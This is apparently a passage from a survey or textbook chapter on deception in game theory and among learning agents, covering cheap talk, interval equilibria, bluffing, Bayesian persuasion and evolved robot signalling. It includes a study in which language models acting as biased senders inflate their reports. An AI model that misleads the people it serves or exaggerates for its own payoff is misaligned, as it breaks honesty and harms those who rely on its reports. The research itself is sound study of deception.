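Suppose again that k = −1, but a rival overhears the sender and takes any offer the sender calls "Good". The sender and receiver have agreed to swap the two words. The sender says "Bad" about a Good offer, the rival doesn't take it, the receiver accepts, and both teammates get 1. The sender has lied in a conversation between two agents with identical rewards, but the lie is meant for the rival, whose interests conflict with theirs. Cases like this, including teams that deceive outsiders in games such as *Among Us*, don't refute the claim, but they show that we can miss the conflict if we look only at the two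 agents who exchange the message.

A sender can also send false messages by mistake. Suppose its sensor reports 30 of 600 Bad offers as Good. The sender passes the reports on, the receiver accepts, and both lose 1 each time. These messages are false and harmful, but they aren't lies, because the sender can't tell that they are false. Sobel likewise judges a lie by what the sender believes, but notes that a law against lying might need a more objective standard. When learning agents share a reward, false messages therefore give an auditor a reason to check what the sender could observe before looking for a motive.

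### Announcing a plan

The argument so far concerns reports about a state the sender can't change. An agent announcing its own next action can have a reason to mislead even though both agents would do best if it told the truth and kept its word. The economist Robert Aumann made this point in 1990 with a version of the stag hunt. In Farrell and Rabin's retelling, two hunters, Artemis and Calliope, each decide whether to hunt stag or rabbits. Artemis's payoff is listed first.

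| | Calliope hunts stag | Calliope hunts rabbits |
|---|---|---|
| Artemis hunts stag | 9, 9 | 0, 8 |
| Artemis hunts rabbits | 8, 0 | 7, 7 |

It is an equilibrium for both players to hunt stag, and it is the best outcome for each of them. But hunting stag is risky, because a player who does it alone gets nothing. If Artemis thinks Calliope will hunt stag with probability q, she gets an average of 9q from hunting stag and 8q + 7(1 − q) from hunting rabbits, so she should hunt stag only if q is above 7/8.

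Before the hunt, Artemis says that she will hunt stag. Farrell and Rabin call this announcement self-committing, because if Calliope believes it and hunts stag, Artemis gets 9 by keeping her word and only 8 by hunting rabbits. But it isn't self-signaling, which would require Artemis to want Calliope to believe it only when it is true. Even if Artemis plans to hunt rabbits, she wants Calliope to hunt stag, since that gives her 8 rather than 7. Aumann concluded that Calliope learns nothing from the announcement, because Artemis would make it whatever she planned.

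Suppose two friends want to eat together and one says which restaurant she is going to. She has no reason to name the wrong one, because she would then eat alone. In a prisoner's dilemma, where each player does better by defecting no matter what the other does, a promise to cooperate is neither self-signaling nor self-committing. The stag hunt lies between these two cases.

Farrell and Rabin accept the force of Aumann's argument but suspect that talking would still help the hunters a good deal. If Artemis expects Calliope to believe her, she has no reason to hunt rabbits. Farrell had suggested in 1988 that Aumann's criticism is compelling if a player chooses her action before her message, but less clearly so if she chooses the message first.

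Charness (2000), in *Self-Serving Cheap Talk*, had students in Barcelona play stag hunts in changing pairs. One player in each pair sent the other a written message about their own action, either before or after choosing it.

| Condition | Senders' messages that announced stag | Pairs in which both chose stag |
|---|---|---|
| No messages | – | 16% |
| Message first, then action | 95% | 86% |
| Action first, then message | 82% | 38% |

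When senders in a stag hunt sent their message before choosing, 94% of those who announced stag then chose it. In a prisoner's dilemma with the same kind of message, 79% of senders announced cooperation, but only about a tenth of those senders cooperated, so a dislike of breaking written promises doesn't seem to explain the stag hunt result.

When senders acted before sending their message, 95 chose the safe action, and 63 of these still announced stag. The receiver then chose stag in only 15 of those 63 cases. Behaviour varied greatly between groups in this condition, and on the most conservative statistical test, Charness could not distinguish it from play without messages. The false announcements closely fit Aumann's reasoning, since a sender who has already chosen the safe action gains if the receiver is misled into choosing stag.

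The evidence on messages sent before acting is less uniform. In *When are Nash equilibria self-enforcing?*, Clark, Kay and Sefton (2001) let both players announce their plans and concluded that agreements are fragile when each player strictly prefers the other to choose a particular action. Charness cites figures from an earlier version of the study, in which players who had both announced stag then chose it only 50% of the time, compared with 96% in a similar game where the safe action paid the same whatever the other player did. In the second game, a player who intends to play safe gains nothing by misleading the other.

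Charness reran the first of these games with one-way written messages, and both players chose the stag action in 84% of pairs. The difference might come from the one-way messages, the use of paper or the participants. Aumann seems to have been right that there is a real motive to mislead, but wrong to infer that announcements can't be informative. Reinforcement learners that begin without a language may not rely on such messages as the students did.

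### The exact condition

In both the stag hunt and the warehouse fire, the sender wants the receiver to do something it wouldn't do if it knew what the sender knows. When Artemis plans to hunt rabbits, she wants Calliope to hunt stag, which Calliope wouldn't do if she knew the plan. The sender in the warehouse wants the robot to drive slowly, which the robot wouldn't do if it knew about the fire. This condition, which a comparison of rewards doesn't capture, must hold for a false belief to earn the sender more than the truth would.

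To write this down, let I be everything the sender knows, including its own plans, and let a_I be the action that the receiver would take if it knew I as well. When messages carry no reward of their own, the sender can do better with a misled receiver than with a fully informed one only if some other action a satisfies

E[u_S(a, θ) | I] > E[u_S(a_I, θ) | I],

where E[· | I] is the average given what the sender knows. If no action satisfies this, the fully informed receiver already does what the sender likes best. If one does, the sender has a motive to deceive, though it may have no message that would bring the action about. In a game with an outsider, the receiver in this condition is whichever agent the sender wants to mislead.

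The condition applies to deception, not to every false statement. The sender that exaggerates to a discounting receiver wants the same action that the receiver would choose if it knew x. The teammate with the limited radio wants the robot to go left, as the robot would if it knew the correct room. Both send a false message because no honest one would have the same effect. A sender rewarded for saying "Good" doesn't want the receiver to accept a Bad offer either, and the receiver's false belief lowers the sender's own payoff by 1.

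When a sender wants a receiver to do something it wouldn't do if informed, the usual reason is that their rewards conflict. A receiver that responds badly to accurate information loses reward, so further training tends to correct the mistake. Training doesn't remove a conflict between rewards, since each agent learns to increase its own. But a well-meant lie can prevent the receiver from correcting its mistake. If the sender always tells the warehouse robot that a fire is a drill, the robot never gets the practice it would need to respond well to the truth.

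## How partial conflict reduces what a sender reveals

When k is positive in the advice game, the sender wants the receiver to accept every offer, whatever the state. Conflicts are often milder. A central bank and its adviser may agree that interest rates should rise with inflation, while the adviser always wants them slightly higher than the bank does. Crawford and Sobel (1982) showed in *Strategic Information Transmission* that, in equilibrium, a sender like this adviser divides the possible states into intervals and can credibly reveal only which interval contains the true one.

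### A sender that wants slightly more

In the standard version of their model, the state x is a random number between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely. The sender observes x and sends a cheap-talk message, and the receiver then chooses an action y. The receiver loses (y − x)², so it wants y to equal x. The sender loses (y − x − b)², so it wants y to equal x + b. Both agents know b, the sender's bias.

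A sender that dislikes misleading people can also be biased. *Truth and Deception*, a 2026 paper, models a sender that gains from a higher price but loses e/2 times the squared gap between that price and its own honest estimate, where e measures how much it dislikes misleading people. Its preferred price is 1/e above its estimate, so doubling e halves the bias.

Suppose b = 0.1 and the receiver believes every number that the sender reports. If x is 0.4, an honest report leads to y = 0.4 and a loss of 0.01 for the sender. If the sender reports 0.5, it gets the action it wants. The sender therefore adds 0.1 to the true state whenever it can. Once the receiver notices, it subtracts 0.1 from every report, and the sender then does better by adding 0.2. Each correction gives the sender a reason to exaggerate more, so for any positive b, no code that reveals x exactly can be an equilibrium.

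### How the intervals arise

A vaguer code can be stable. Suppose the receiver responds to "low" with y = 0.15 and to "high" with y = 0.65. The sender chooses the message that leads to the action closer to x + 0.1. The two actions are equally close when x + 0.1 = 0.4, so the sender says "low" if x is below 0.3 and "high" if x is above 0.3. A receiver that knows this should choose the midpoint of 0 and 0.3 after "low" and the midpoint of 0.3 and 1 after "high". These are 0.15 and 0.65, the actions we started with, so neither agent gains by changing its strategy.

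The same reasoning gives the equilibria for any bias. Let two neighbouring intervals run from s to t and from t to u. The receiver's actions are the midpoints, (s + t)/2 and (t + u)/2. In state t, the sender must be indifferent between the two messages, because it prefers the lower action just below t and the higher one just above. Its ideal action, t + b, must therefore lie halfway between the midpoints:

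t + b = (s + 2t + u)/4,

which rearranges to

u − t = (t − s) + 4b.

Each interval is longer than the one below it by 4b. If the two had equal lengths, the sender's bias would make it prefer the upper message at the boundary state t. Lengthening the upper interval moves its midpoint further from t, until the action that follows the upper message is as far above the sender's ideal as the action that follows the lower message is below it. Messages about higher states are therefore less precise.

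If there are N intervals and the lowest has length L, the lengths add up to NL + 2N(N − 1)b. This sum must equal 1, so

L = (1 − 2N(N − 1)b)/N.

Since L has to be positive, an equilibrium with N intervals exists only if 2N(N − 1)b is less than 1. For b = 0.1, this expression is 0.4 with two intervals and 1.2 with three, so the agents can have at most two intervals.

The sender cannot get around this limit with a cleverer code. If an equilibrium uses two different actions, the sender is indifferent between them in some state t, and the receiver takes the lower one only in states up to t. The lower action is therefore at most t, so it is at least b below the sender's ideal of t + b. The higher action must be equally far above that ideal, so the two actions are at least 2b apart. Wolitzky uses a more general form of this argument to prove that every equilibrium consists of a limited number of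 intervals.

### What the conflict costs

After a message that places x in an interval of length ℓ, the receiver's average loss is ℓ²/12. With b = 0.1, x falls in the lower interval 30% of the time and in the upper one 70% of the time, so the average is

0.3 × 0.3²/12 + 0.7 × 0.7²/12 ≈ 0.031.

With no information, the receiver would choose 0.5 every time and lose 1/12 (about 0.083) on average, compared with zero if it had full information.

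The sender's average loss is the receiver's plus b². The sender's loss expands to (y − x)² − 2b(y − x) + b², where the first term is the receiver's loss. The receiver chooses the average of x given each message, so the middle term averages to zero. The table gives both average losses in the equilibrium with the most intervals.

| Bias b | Intervals | Shortest and longest | Receiver's average loss | Sender's average loss |
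|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.02 and 0.26 | 0.003 | 0.003 |
| 0.04 | 4 | 0.01 and 0.49 | 0.013 | 0.015 |
| 0.08 | 3 | 0.01 and 0.65 | 0.026 | 0.033 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.30 and 0.70 | 0.031 | 0.041 |
| 0.2 | 2 | 0.10 and 0.90 | 0.061 | 0.101 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 1 | 0.083 | 0.146 |

With two intervals, the boundary is at 1/2 − 2b. It reaches 0 at b = 0.25, and from that point on only babbling is possible. The agents' interests are still far from opposed there, because both want a higher action when the state is higher. If the sender could report honestly and be believed, each would lose 0.083 less on average than under babbling.

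The sender therefore loses from its own motive to exaggerate. At b = 0.1, its average loss would be only 0.01 if its reports were honest and trusted, compared with 0.041 in the two-interval equilibrium. The vague report suits it in some states, such as x = 0.55, where "high" leads the receiver to choose exactly the 0.65 the sender wants. But if x is 0.95, the sender wants 1.05 and still gets 0.65. It would rather reveal the state, but if the receiver believed the claim "x is 0.95", the sender would also make that claim in state 0.85, where it wants 0.95. Cheap talk gives the sender no way to commit in advance to honest reports.

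### Vague truths and transparent lies

The sender in the two-interval equilibrium can avoid saying anything false by wording its messages as "x is below 0.3" and "x is 0.3 or more". Sobel shows that truthful but incomplete messages can produce every equilibrium outcome in this model. In a 2025 lecture published by MIT OpenCourseWare, a student suggested that the sender would sometimes be lying when it said "high". The lecturer replied, "I wouldn't say the sender is lying", because the message reveals only which side of the boundary the state is on.

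Sobel also shows that the sender can produce the same outcomes by lying. If the receiver knew the code, the sender could say "x is exactly 0.7" in every state below 0.3 and "x is exactly 0.95" in every other state. The amount of information lost depends on the bias and not on how many statements are false, which depends on the code the agents have settled on.

In equilibrium, the receiver is not fooled on average, because the states in which the sender says "high" average 0.65, which is the action the receiver takes. It can still do badly in a particular state. If x is 0.32, its loss is about 0.109 after "high" but would have been about 0.029 after "low". In every state between 0.3 and 0.4, the receiver would do better with 0.15, but the sender prefers 0.65 and says "high". These messages, a tenth of the total, are damaging in Sobel's sense but not deceptive under his formal definition, because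 "low" would have ruled out the true state and so could not have made the receiver's belief more accurate.

The receiver knows that this happens but can't tell when, so it still does better to listen than to ignore every message. The same is true in the advice game when the sender lies about a third of the Bad offers.

Successful lies would hurt the receiver less than this vagueness does. Suppose the receiver believed every number, and the sender added 0.1 to each state but never reported more than 1. The receiver's action would be too high in almost every state, but never by more than 0.1, and its average loss would be about 0.009. The sender would lose almost nothing. This arrangement isn't stable, because the receiver can do better still by subtracting 0.1, and the sender would then exaggerate more. Conflict leaves both agents worse off here because the receiver has good reason not to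 believe precise reports.

### Other states and other biases

The result that any positive bias prevents full honesty depends on the sender being able to exaggerate slightly. Wolitzky gives an example with only four states: 0, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. With a bias of 0.1875, a sender in state 0 would rather claim 0.25, because the resulting action is only 0.0625 from the sender's ideal. If we lower the bias to 0.1, the same claim overshoots the ideal by 0.15, while the truth falls short by only 0.1. Complete honesty is then an equilibrium, although the same bias allows only two intervals when x can take any value. Agents with a few widely spaced states may therefore report honestly despite a conflict of interest.

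A smaller conflict of interest doesn't always improve communication. In the standard model, less bias means more informative messages. *Strategic Communication with a Small Conflict of Interest* (Dilmé, 2022) finds that this holds more generally if the agents' aims move closer together uniformly across states. But it can fail if they move closer only in some states.

Suppose the sender wants higher actions than the receiver does when x is low and lower actions when x is high, and the upward bias is stronger. The intervals get longer as x rises from 0 while the bias is upward, then get shorter once it is downward. Weakening the downward bias brings the sender's preferences closer to the receiver's, but the intervals then shorten less, so high states become harder to tell apart. Dilmé gives the example of a new central banker who is as strict about high inflation as the old one but more lenient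 about low inflation. This change may worsen communication enough to hurt everyone.

A sender can sometimes be informative even when it wants the same thing in every state. Wolitzky describes a seller with two goods and a buyer who will buy at most one. The seller cares only about making a sale. The value of each good to the buyer is a random number between 0 and 1, and so is the value of buying nothing. Only the buyer knows the value of buying nothing. Without communication, the buyer expects either good to be worth 1/2 and buys with probability 1/2. If the seller says which good is better, the buyer expects that one to be worth 2/3 and buys with probability 2/3. Both gain, and the seller has no reason to name the worse good, since a sale is equally likely whichever good it names.

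But the seller has no reason to name the better good either. Wolitzky warns that equilibria that depend on this indifference may not be robust, because a slight preference for selling one of the goods could determine what the seller says. A learning algorithm would have the same problem, because neither answer would earn the seller more reward.

### Which equilibrium the agents reach

Even in the standard model, a given bias usually allows several equilibria. At b = 0.01, there is one for every number of intervals from one to seven, and the one-interval equilibrium is babbling. Crawford and Sobel show that both agents prefer the equilibrium with the most intervals before the sender learns the state, but the sender may prefer one with fewer intervals afterwards. With b = 0.1 and x = 0.4, babbling leads to y = 0.5, which is the sender's ideal action, while both actions in the two-interval equilibrium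 miss that ideal by at least 0.15.

Chen, Kartik and Sobel (2008), in *Selecting Cheap-Talk Equilibria*, give a more formal argument for the most informative equilibrium. They propose keeping only the equilibria in which a sender in the lowest state would not gain by proving what the state is. The idea is that a sender biased upwards should be believed when it admits to the lowest state. With b = 0.1, such a sender wants y = 0.1. Under babbling it gets y = 0.5 and loses 0.16, so it would rather reveal the state, get y = 0 and lose 0.01. With two intervals it gets y = 0.15 and loses only 0.0025, so it would not gain by revealing the state. In the standard model, only the equilibrium with the most intervals passes this test. Chen and colleagues justify the test partly by adding a few honest senders and trusting receivers, or a small penalty for lying.

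These arguments help a theorist choose among equilibria, but they don't describe how two programs that begin by sending and reading random messages would arrive at an equilibrium with seven intervals, or even two. The claim that the receiver isn't fooled also assumes that the receiver already knows the sender's strategy. Crawford (2017), in *Modeling Strategic Communication*, says this assumption could rest on experience with similar games or on strong assumptions about what the players know of each other's beliefs. He argues that people facing a new game often have neither. Learning agents also start without the experience, though they can acquire it.

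Language models that play this game without practice don't reach an equilibrium. Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026), in *Truthful AI Advisors*, had eight models play the sender, told them the state, the bias and the payoffs, and collected more than 39,000 messages. Like reinforcement learners in simulations of the game, the models became less informative as the bias grew. But unless the prompt mentioned intervals, they typically reported the state plus their bias. On a scale from 0 for babbling to 1 for full revelation, their messages averaged 0.82 to 0.96 across the positive biases, while the most informative equilibria score 0.18 to 0.53. These averages leave out one model that often ignored the required format. Telling the models to maximise their own payoff made almost no difference.

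After the researchers told the models how many intervals the equilibrium had, the four newer reasoning models named a correct interval in 20% to 99% of their messages, depending on the model and the bias. The older models almost never did.

Senders gained nothing in this experiment by adding the bias to every report. Hasani Balyani and colleagues had fitted the receiver, a statistical procedure, to each sender's messages, so it learned to subtract the constant exaggeration and recovered nearly the true state. The sender's loss was about b², the same as if it had reported honestly. If the receiver had taken the numbers literally, the same messages would have given the sender almost exactly the actions it wanted.

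## Why a lie needs a receiver with reason to believe it

A sender gains by exaggerating only if the receiver doesn't correct for it. Conflicting interests give the sender a motive to lie, but the more they conflict, the more reason the receiver has to discount what it hears. Something else therefore has to give the receiver a reason to believe the lie.

### Cheap talk in a zero-sum game

Suppose the sender sees the result of a fair coin toss and says "heads" or "tails", and the receiver then guesses the result. If the guess is correct, the receiver's payoff is 1 and the sender's is -1. If it is wrong, the payoffs are reversed. Without messages, the receiver is right half the time and both players' average payoff is 0.

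If the sender told the truth 60% of the time, the receiver could believe every report and average a payoff of 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. If the sender lied 60% of the time, the receiver could guess the opposite of every report and again average 0.2. The sender avoids a loss only if exactly half of its reports are true, in which case they carry no information.

Similar reasoning applies to every two-player zero-sum game. Let v be the value of the game without messages, meaning that the receiver can guarantee itself an average payoff of v and the sender can prevent it from getting more. With cheap talk, the receiver can still guarantee v by ignoring the messages, and the sender can still hold it to v by babbling and otherwise playing as before. In any equilibrium, the receiver therefore averages exactly v and the sender −v.

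Crawford (2019), in *Deceived while Rational?*, concludes that messages in such games must be uninformative and that the receiver must ignore them. Strictly speaking, the messages can still carry information that doesn't change the receiver's best action. If the coin landed heads 90% of the time, the sender could reveal enough to move the receiver's estimate to 85% or 95%, and the receiver would guess heads either way.

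Cheap talk also fails in the advice game with k = 1, even though that game is mixed-motive rather than zero-sum. The sender wants the receiver to accept every offer. If one message led to acceptance more often than another, the sender would use it in both states, and it would reveal nothing. The receiver therefore declines every offer, as it would without messages, and the sender gains nothing by lying about Bad offers.

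### Lies that depend on honest senders

Now suppose the receiver deals with many senders and can't tell them apart. A share h of them are aligned with the receiver (k = −1) and report honestly. The rest are opposed (k = 1) and say "Good" about everything. All the senders say "Good" about the 40% of offers that are Good, but only the opposed ones say it about the 60% that are Bad. The probability that a "Good" message is true is therefore

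0.4 / (0.4 + 0.6(1 − h)).

This is more than one half, making it worthwhile for the receiver to accept, once h exceeds one third.

| Aligned share h | "Good" messages that are true | Response to "Good" | Opposed sender's average | Aligned sender's average | Receiver's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | Decline | 0 | – | 0 |
| 0.2 | 45% | Decline | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 57% | Accept | 1 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
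| 0.8 | 77% | Accept | 1 | 0.4 | 0.28 |
| 1 | 100% | Accept | – | 0.4 | 0.4 |

At h = 0.5, each opposed sender averages 1, compared with 0.4 if it reported honestly. At h = 0.2, the opposed senders have the same rewards and send the same messages but earn nothing. The aligned senders also earn nothing, although all their reports are true, because the receiver can't distinguish them from the liars.

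Lying earns senders something here only because other senders are honest. Impostors in *Among Us* depend on honest players in much the same way, and so do some animal mimics. *When Less is More* (Vieira and Fontanari, 2025) mentions the viceroy butterfly, which resembles the poisonous monarch and whose interests are opposed to those of the birds that hunt it. The resemblance protects viceroys only if the birds meet enough monarchs. Likewise, if designers kept copying whichever senders earned the most, opposed senders would spread until h fell below one third, and then no sender would earn anything.

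Sobel describes a model by Morgan and Stocken that mixes biased and unbiased senders in the setting of Crawford and Sobel's interval equilibria. This mixture, too, creates more opportunities for deception than biased senders alone.

### Receivers that reason only a few steps

A receiver may also believe a lie because it hasn't thought hard enough about the sender's motives. *Lying for Strategic Advantage* (Crawford, 2003) starts from the Allied invasion of France in 1944. The Allies placed a fake invasion force in the Thames Estuary to suggest a landing at Calais, then landed in Normandy. The Germans had concentrated their defences at Calais, even though the signal came from an enemy and was easy to fake.

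In Crawford's model, some players start from the literal meaning of a message and reason only a few steps further. The simplest receiver believes the message, and a sender that expects this lies. A slightly more sophisticated receiver expects the lie and assumes the opposite of the message, and a sender that expects this reversal tells the truth. Other players are fully rational and know how common each type is. If most players are rational, talk makes no difference to the outcome. If few players are, a rational sender chooses the message that fools the most common type of receiver.

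In the coin game, if 30% of receivers believe every report and the rest guess at random, a sender that always lies gets an average payoff of 0.3, even though the game is zero-sum.

Distrust doesn't necessarily protect a receiver. In the Chinese novel *Three Kingdoms*, which Crawford also discusses, the general Kongming waits in ambush on the Huarong Road and lights campfires there. His fleeing enemy, Cao Cao, takes the fires for a trick, chooses that road and rides into the ambush. The fires are a true signal, but they deceive Cao Cao because he expects a lie. Similarly, in the coin game, a receiver that always guesses the opposite of the report loses every time to an honest sender.

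People tend to believe senders more than they should. Crawford reports a 2010 experiment by Wang, Spezio and Camerer in which the state, the message and the action were each a number from 1 to 5. The receiver wanted the action to match the state, and the sender wanted it to be higher by 0, 1 or 2. With a bias of 2, the messages carry no information in any equilibrium (babbling), so the receiver should always choose 3. But senders' messages rose with the true state, and receivers chose higher actions than those messages justified. The actions followed the state less closely as the bias grew, as Crawford and Sobel's theory suggests.

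Accurate statistics can also mislead a receiver that groups different situations together. Sobel describes a model by Ettinger and Jehiel in which two players play a zero-sum game twice. Half of the players in the first role always choose "up". The other half choose "up" in the first round and "down" in the second. Their opponent knows only that the second group chooses "up" half the time overall. After seeing "up" in the first round, the opponent calculates a 0.5/(0.5 + 0.25) = 2/3 chance that the player always chooses "up", when the correct figure is still 1/2. It therefore prepares for another "up" and loses heavily when the player chooses "down".

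Receivers that are easy to fool can persist through evolution or further training, because the drawbacks of sophistication can outweigh its benefits. In Heller and Mohlin's model in *Coevolution of Deception and Preferences* (2019), more sophisticated players can deceive less sophisticated ones, but their greater cognitive ability lowers their fitness. For rock-paper-scissors, which is zero-sum, Heller and Mohlin construct a stable population with several levels of sophistication. The more sophisticated players beat the others, but their winnings only offset the fitness they lose by being more sophisticated.

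### Receivers that learn slowly

A receiver that learns from experience may trust a sender because the sender used to be honest. Suppose the receiver in the advice game keeps a record of the last 100 offers the sender called "Good", and accepts the next one if more than half of them were in fact Good. After a long honest period, an opposed sender starts calling every offer "Good". Since 60% of these offers are Bad, after n of them the record contains about 100 − 0.6n Good offers. The count falls to 50 after about 83 offers, and the receiver then stops accepting.

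By then the receiver has accepted about 50 Bad offers and 33 Good ones. The sender has earned 83, compared with 33 if it had stayed honest, and the receiver has lost 17 overall. If the record covered 1,000 offers, all these amounts would be ten times as large. The receiver eventually stops trusting the sender, which must then rebuild that trust before it can profit from lying again.

Vieira and Fontanari studied such reversals in a version of the coin game with a population of senders and a population of receivers. Each sender always lies or always tells the truth, and each receiver always believes or always disbelieves. A sender gains b_S if the receiver is wrong and loses c_S if it is right, while a receiver gains b_R if it is right and loses c_R if it is wrong. Players copy more successful players in their own role. In very large populations, with x as the share of liars and y as the share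 of believers, the changes are proportional to

dx/dt = (b_S + c_S) x(1 − x)(2y − 1)

dy/dt = −(b_R + c_R) y(1 − y)(2x − 1).

If most senders are honest and most receivers believe them, lying spreads because receivers believe the lies, and disbelief then spreads because most senders are lying. Once most receivers disbelieve what they hear, telling the truth misleads them, so honesty spreads, and trust follows. The populations keep circling the babbling point, where x and y are both one half, without getting closer to it.

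While this continues, one role is usually gaining at the other's expense, but the gains cancel out over a full cycle. The share of liars ends each cycle where it began, so by the first equation y must average one half. Each role's average payoff is therefore the same as it would get from babbling.

The philosopher Elliott Wagner showed in 2012 that instability can keep messages informative in a zero-sum signalling game. In his example, the payoffs resemble those of rock-paper-scissors, and senders and receivers adapt by the replicator dynamics. Their behaviour is chaotic and never settles into an equilibrium, so the messages still carry some information, although they would carry none in equilibrium. Informative messages between learning agents therefore don't prove that the agents' interests partly agree.

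Standard learning algorithms can cycle in a similar way. Garrido-Merchán had two learners play rock-paper-scissors using regret matching, a method that favours actions that would have done better in the past. Their strategies kept cycling, but after 20,000 rounds the average strategy was within half a percentage point of playing each action a third of the time. Evaluating only the average strategy could miss periods when one agent was exploiting the other.

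#### Which role wins

The endless cycles in Vieira and Fontanari's model require very large populations. In simulations with 50 to 1,000 players in each role, random fluctuations eventually eliminated one of the two strategies in one of the roles. The role that first loses a strategy loses the game. If only honest senders remain, for instance, believers take over among the receivers and win every round from then on.

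The role with more at stake usually loses a strategy first. Players in the model copy a more successful peer with a probability proportional to the difference in payoffs, which is b_S + c_S for senders and b_R + c_R for receivers, so the role with the larger difference changes faster. As the populations grow, the slower role becomes almost certain to win. When the senders win, either liars face believers or honest senders face disbelievers. These two outcomes are equally likely if each strategy starts with half of its population.

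Slow learning helps the receiver here, whereas it hurt the receiver that kept a record of 100 offers. This is because a strategy that dies out in these simulations can't return, so the role that learns faster can get stuck. A learning agent that occasionally tries other actions could escape. Programmers can also set an agent's learning rate separately from its rewards, so the agent with more at stake doesn't have to learn faster. Vieira and Fontanari suggest that their result favours subtle, low-risk manipulation over high-stakes deception, for example on social media. That conclusion seems too broad to draw from a model in which lying can disappear permanently.

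### Bluffing in poker

Two-player poker is zero-sum, but bluffing is part of good play. In Kuhn poker, a very small version, each player puts in one chip and receives one card from a deck of a jack, a queen and a king. The first player can check or bet another chip. After a bet, the second player can fold and lose one chip, or call. After a call, the player with the higher card wins two chips from the other. If the first player checks, the second player can also check or bet.

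If the first player had the jack and merely said "I have the king", the second player could ignore the statement without penalty. But after a bet, the second player has to either risk another chip or give up the first one. Bluffing therefore doesn't contradict the zero-sum argument, which covers only messages that don't affect payoffs.

Suppose the second player has the queen, and let the first player bet with probability α when holding the jack and β when holding the king. Calling wins 2 against the jack and loses 2 against the king, while folding loses 1. The second player is indifferent between them when

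2α − 2β = −(α + β),

which gives β = 3α. If bluffs were rarer than this, the queen would always fold, and it would pay to bluff more. If they were more common, the queen would always call, and it would pay to bluff less.

At this ratio, three quarters of the bets against a queen are made with a king. Seeing a bet lowers the second player's probability for the jack from 1/2 to 1/4, so a bet with the jack is misleading. The bluff works because enough of the other bets are honest, as with the opposed senders in the advice game, but here the same player makes both the honest and the misleading bets.

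In equilibrium, the first player loses an average of one chip with the jack whether they bluff or give up, because an opponent with the king always calls and one with the queen calls a third of the time. Bluffing with the jack helps the first player in hands where they hold the king, because an opponent with the queen would never call if every bet came from a king. Garrido-Merchán calculates that the first player loses an average of 1/18 of a chip per hand when both play optimally.

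Military feints that use real resources can also work between fully rational opponents. Sobel discusses a model by Hendricks and McAfee in which an attacker divides its forces between two fronts and the defender sees only an unreliable signal of how the forces are divided. Sending troops to the less valuable front may mislead the defender, but it weakens the main attack.

### Lying by a known policy

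In the earlier advice game where every sender is opposed, the receiver declines everything. The sender can do much better if it commits to a message policy before seeing any offers and the receiver knows the policy. Economists call this Bayesian persuasion.

The best policy for the sender is to say "Good" about all the Good offers and two thirds of the Bad ones. Out of 1,000 offers, the sender calls 800 "Good", of which 400 are Good and 400 are Bad. The receiver breaks even on average by accepting these offers, so acceptance can rise from 0 to 80%. If the receiver accepts only when it expects to gain, the sender can lie slightly less often. The sender averages 0.8, twice what it would get from complete honesty. The receiver averages 0, the same as without messages.

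No policy can raise acceptance above 80%. The receiver accepts only if it estimates at least a 50% chance that an offer is Good, and its estimates must average 40% over all offers, so it can accept at most 0.4/0.5 = 80% of them.

Garrido-Merchán gives a courtroom example in which 30% of defendants are guilty and a judge convicts if guilt is at least 50% likely. The prosecutor commits to an investigation that always implicates the guilty but also implicates three in seven of the innocent. The judge then convicts 60% of defendants, and half of those convicted are innocent.

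A sender that commits to lying about two thirds of its Bad offers produces the same mix of messages as a population in which one third of the senders are aligned, so the receiver has the same reason to believe a "Good" message. Without that commitment, the sender would call the remaining Bad offers "Good" as well, and the receiver would go back to declining every offer.

Committing to a method of investigation also isn't enough. Lyu and Suen (2022), in *Information Design in Cheap Talk*, study a sender that publicly chooses how to investigate but can then report whatever it likes. If the sender ranks the receiver's actions the same way in both states, and the receiver shares that ranking in one of them, the receiver learns nothing. The opposed sender in the advice game meets both conditions.

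A program can be committed in this sense if its weights are fixed and the receiver has learned how it behaves. Training can have a similar effect if the sender's policy changes so slowly that the receiver fully adapts between updates. The sender's reward then depends on how the receiver responds to the whole policy, which favours lying often but not always.

Whether this is deception is disputed. Calling a Bad offer "Good" raises the receiver's probability for the wrong state from 40% to 50%, and the receiver loses 1 by accepting. The message "Bad" would have revealed the truth. The false message is therefore deceptive and damaging by Sobel's definitions.

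However, the receiver knows the policy, and its estimate of 50% is correct for offers the sender calls "Good". The receiver also does no worse on average than it would without messages. Sobel cites Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani, who define deception as creating and exploiting false beliefs. They consider such beliefs "clearly incompatible with traditional equilibrium analysis", because players in equilibrium interpret messages correctly given the strategies in use. The sender's policy would not be deceptive on this view.

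But a poker bluff in equilibrium wouldn't either, nor would the lies that opposed senders tell when half of the senders are honest. Judging each message separately seems better. A receiver who knows how often the sender lies has the right estimate for the 800 offers as a group but still doesn't know which 400 are Bad, and the sender profits from each Bad offer the receiver accepts.

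## What learning agents do when only the rewards change

Agents that start with random signals may never reach an equilibrium. Researchers have studied what such agents do by keeping the task fixed and varying how closely the agents' interests align. Some of the earliest results came from simulated robots that evolved over hundreds of generations.

### Robots that compete for food

Floreano, Mitri and colleagues (2007), in *Evolutionary Conditions for the Emergence of Communication in Robots*, put ten robots in an arena with a food source and a poison source. Both glowed red, and a robot could tell them apart only at close range. Every twentieth of a second, a robot gained a point if it was at the food and lost a point if it was at the poison. Each robot could also switch on a blue light without penalty, and the light had no preset meaning. The robots' interests conflicted because only eight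 of the ten could fit around the food, so a robot that attracted others there might lose its place.

The robots didn't learn during their lives. Thirty genes set the connections in each robot's neural network, and after each generation a program copied the genes of successful robots, with some mutation and mixing, so being copied took the place of reward. To vary who benefited from a signal, the researchers made the robots in a colony either clones or unrelated, and had the program copy either the best 20% of individual robots or all the robots in the best 20% of colonies. They ran each combination 20 times for 500 generations, and compared the results with those of colonies whose blue lights were disabled.

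| Robots that reproduced | Colonies of clones | Colonies of unrelated robots |
|---|---|---|
| All robots in the best colonies | Lights raised performance | Lights raised performance |
| The best individual robots | Lights raised performance | Lights lowered performance |

A robot that guided its clone to food helped spread its own genes. When whole colonies reproduced, even unrelated robots succeeded or failed together. Only unrelated robots selected as individuals had nothing to gain by helping each other.

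When the robots were clones and whole colonies reproduced, the robots had shared interests and evolved two signalling codes. In 12 of the 20 runs, they lit up near the food and approached blue light. In the other eight they lit up near the poison, and in seven of those they avoided blue light. Robots using the food code scored about 260 points on average and those using the poison code 197, yet no run switched codes in the last 200 generations. Changing either the signals or the responses would have broken the existing code.

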